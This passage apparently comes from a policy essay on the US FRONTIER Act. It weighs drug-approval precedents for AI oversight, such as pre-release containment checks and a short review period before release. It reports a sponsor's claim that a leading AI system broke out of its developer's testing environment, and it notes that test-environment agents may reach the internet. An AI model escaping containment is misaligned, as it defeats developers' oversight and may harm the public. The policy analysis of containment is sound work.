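An order against a foreign developer would not delete the copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Officials could still restrict large cloud companies and app stores that offer the model, but this would reduce casual misuse much more than misuse by skilled attackers with their own computers.

Unlike an untested drug in a laboratory, a model can also harm the public before its release, because an AI agent in a company's test environment may have a route to the internet. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed out that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Another sponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, later sought to add rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER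 Act*). A veto that applied only to public release would not prevent such escapes.

Medicines law is a better model here than it first appears, because it applies before a drug goes on sale. In the United States, a company must send its plans to the regulator before it first gives a new drug to people, and the regulator can put the trial on hold. The equivalent for AI would be a check on containment before a company lets a powerful new model work inside its own systems. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to internal use, but only after the secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

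The US drug law of 1938 may be a better precedent for AI than the law of 1962. Under a similar rule, a developer could submit a model two or three weeks before release and then release it unless officials objected in time. Testers would be guaranteed a short period with every leading model, and a slow or understaffed office could not block a release by doing nothing. However, a dangerous model could still be released if the testers missed the problem. The FRONTIER Act has no such waiting period, and a developer could publish its safety report on the day it released the model.
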